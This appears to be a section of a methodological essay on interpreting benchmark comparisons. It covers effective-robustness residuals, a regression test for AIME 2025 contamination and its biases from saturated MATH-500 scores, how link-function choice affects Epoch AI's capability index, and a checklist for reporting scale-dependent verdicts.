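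The result also depends on which altered test is used. One classifier lost all of its advantage on ImageNetV2 but kept some of it on ObjectNet and on ImageNet-R, another set of altered images. Since its ImageNet accuracy was the same in all three comparisons, a general loss of robustness can't fully explain these results.

Results for individual images provide evidence that doesn't depend on any scale. Every standard classifier got the same 4.8% of the ImageNet validation images wrong. At its peak, the best pretrained classifier got 237 of these (10%) right. This suggests that different images are difficult for it, which is a stronger reason than the height of its residual to treat it as a different kind of model.

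A positive residual doesn't show that a change to a model was useful. Suppose a change lowers a classifier's accuracy from 95% to 90% on the old images and from 87.8% to 83% on the new ones. The classifier is now 3.5 points above the CIFAR-10 baseline but worse on both tests. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* therefore adds relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the altered test, and requires both measures to be positive. No rescaling of the scores affects this requirement, because it depends only on the signs of the measures.

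### A contamination test with a saturated reference

Zhang and colleagues' AIME 2025 regression also uses residuals from a logit line, where $\gamma$ is the shift for models released after the AIME problems. Only those later models could have benefited from leaked AIME 2025 questions, but any of the models could have benefited from leaked MATH-500 questions because they all came out after MATH-500.

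The regression used only the 90 models whose MATH-500 scores fell in the range that both groups cover. The estimate of $\gamma$ was positive, with a p-value of 0.15. If there were no real shift, chance would produce an estimate at least this far from zero about 15% of the time. Zhang and colleagues found no clear evidence of contamination, but they don't rule out a modest effect.

The result is also compatible with a large shift. If the p-value is two-sided, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to 2.4 times the estimated shift. If the two groups are equal in size and the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.8 logits, the true shift would have to be about 0.47 logits for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. For a model that would otherwise score 50% on AIME, a shift of that size changes the score by about 12 percentage points.

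Saturated MATH-500 scores add a bias. The test has 500 problems, so a model at 90% has a standard error of 0.15 logits, a model at 97% has 0.26, and a model at 99% has 0.45. This noise makes the fitted slope too shallow, so the line underpredicts the stronger group. If the later models are stronger, they end up above the line without any contamination. The estimate of $\gamma$ is then too high by

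$$\beta\,(1-\lambda)\,D$$

where $\beta$ is the true slope, $D$ is the difference between the groups' average true logits on MATH-500, and $\lambda$ is the share of the variance within each group that isn't noise. With $\beta = 1.5$, $D = 0.8$ and $\lambda = 0.8$, the bias is 0.24 logits, or 6 points for a model at 50% on AIME.

Restricting the data to overlapping scores reduces $D$, but probably not to zero. Suppose an earlier and a later model both score 97% on MATH-500. If earlier models are weaker on average, the earlier model's score is more likely to be due to luck. The later model will then tend to do better on AIME, where the problems still separate the two.

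Errors in the answer key would push $\gamma$ in the same direction. If ten of the 500 answers in the key were wrong, the highest reachable score would be 98%. An improvement from 90% to 97% would then be a gain of 2.15 logits, but the uncorrected formula gives 1.28. The gains on AIME would look too large relative to the gains on MATH-500, mostly among the strongest models.

Both distortions bias the estimate of $\gamma$ upward, so an estimate that is still insignificant is weaker evidence of contamination than the p-value suggests. However, the estimate could also be biased downward if later models have seen more leaked MATH-500 questions than earlier ones, because their inflated MATH-500 scores would hide some of the AIME contamination.

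The simplest check is to repeat the regression without models that score above 95% on MATH-500, and again with a harder reference test. If $\gamma$ is large only when the models near the ceiling are included, saturation is the more likely explanation. If $\gamma$ stays about the same size without them, contamination or a new training method becomes more plausible. Epoch AI similarly restricts its single-domain capability indices to models that score between 5% and 95%, after rescaling, on at least two benchmarks in the domain.

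### Are the steps of a capability index equal?

A capability index seems to avoid these problems by replacing percentages with a scale that has no ceiling. Epoch AI describes its index as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It also treats a change in the index's slope over time as a sign that progress has sped up or slowed down.

Benchmark scores alone can't establish that the steps are equal, because stretching the ability scale unevenly doesn't change the predicted scores if the link functions change to match. The index has definite units only because Epoch AI assumes a logistic link function for every benchmark.

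The assumed link function can determine whether progress seems to accelerate. Suppose the leading model scores 50% on a benchmark one year, 90% the next and 99% the year after. The second gain is larger than the first in logits but smaller in probits, so progress appears to speed up under a logistic link function and slow down under a normal one.

An index combines many benchmarks, and a model near the ceiling of one is often in the middle of another, where logits and probits are almost proportional. Switching to another standard link function would therefore mostly change the distances between neighbouring models, and would usually leave their order and the long-run trend about the same. The choice of link function gives little reason to doubt that models improved greatly over several years, but good reason to doubt a small change in the rate of improvement.

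A more serious concern is that the fit assumes every benchmark has the same S-shape, apart from a shift and a stretch. It relies on this assumption to distinguish a burst of progress from a change in the tests. If newer benchmarks have a different shape, the trend can bend when they enter the index, even if the models are improving at a steady pace. Before reporting an acceleration, an analyst should check whether it remains with another link function, and with the benchmarks from before or after the bend left out.

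Epoch AI says that other quantities needn't be linear in the units of its index. For example, its rule of thumb is that 5 points double the time horizon. GPT-5 has an index value of 150 and a horizon of 137 minutes, so the rule implies that a rise from 140 to 150 adds 103 minutes, while a rise from 100 to 110 adds 24 seconds. The two steps are equal in the logarithm of the horizon but very unequal in working time, so whether they are equally impressive depends on the scale one chooses.

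### How to report a verdict

An analyst can't test every possible scale, but it takes little work to show which conclusions depend on the choice among the usual ones.

1. Before fitting anything, write down the exact claim, such as "later models score higher on B at the same A score" or "the shift is larger for strong models".
2. Correct both tests for guessing and wrong answer keys, and mark the models whose A scores are too close to a limit to be informative.
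3. Keep only the range of A scores that both groups cover, and state how many models from each group are in it.
4. Compare earlier and later models with nearly equal A scores, and note which group is ahead at the low end of the range and at the high end.
5. Estimate the shift on at least two scales, preferably raw, logit and probit. Convert each estimate to points on B at two or three stated A scores, with error margins.
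6. Treat models outside the common range separately, and list the prediction from each scale next to the actual score.
7. Publish all the verdicts, including those that disagree.

Suppose earlier models follow the four-ninths rule, and later models are always 0.2 logits higher on B. Both groups cover A scores from 60% to 90%. One further model scores 98% on A and 93% on B. Leaving out the error margins, the report could look like this:

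| Claim | Raw | Logit | Probit | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later models lead at 60% and at 90% on A | yes | yes | yes | supported |
| The lead shrinks as models improve | from 4.9 to 3.0 points | constant at 0.20 | from 0.12 to 0.11 | depends on the scale |
| The model at 98% on A breaks the earlier pattern | 2 points above the prediction | 3 points below | 2 points below | undecided |

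In the last row, each line passes through the earlier models' scores at 60% and 90% on A. The analyst can report with some confidence that later models have a small lead, if it exceeds the noise. The analyst can't tell whether the lead is shrinking without a separate reason to trust one scale, such as lower held-out errors on models near both ends of the range. To judge the model at 98%, the analyst would need earlier models that score about as high on A, or a harder test in place of A.
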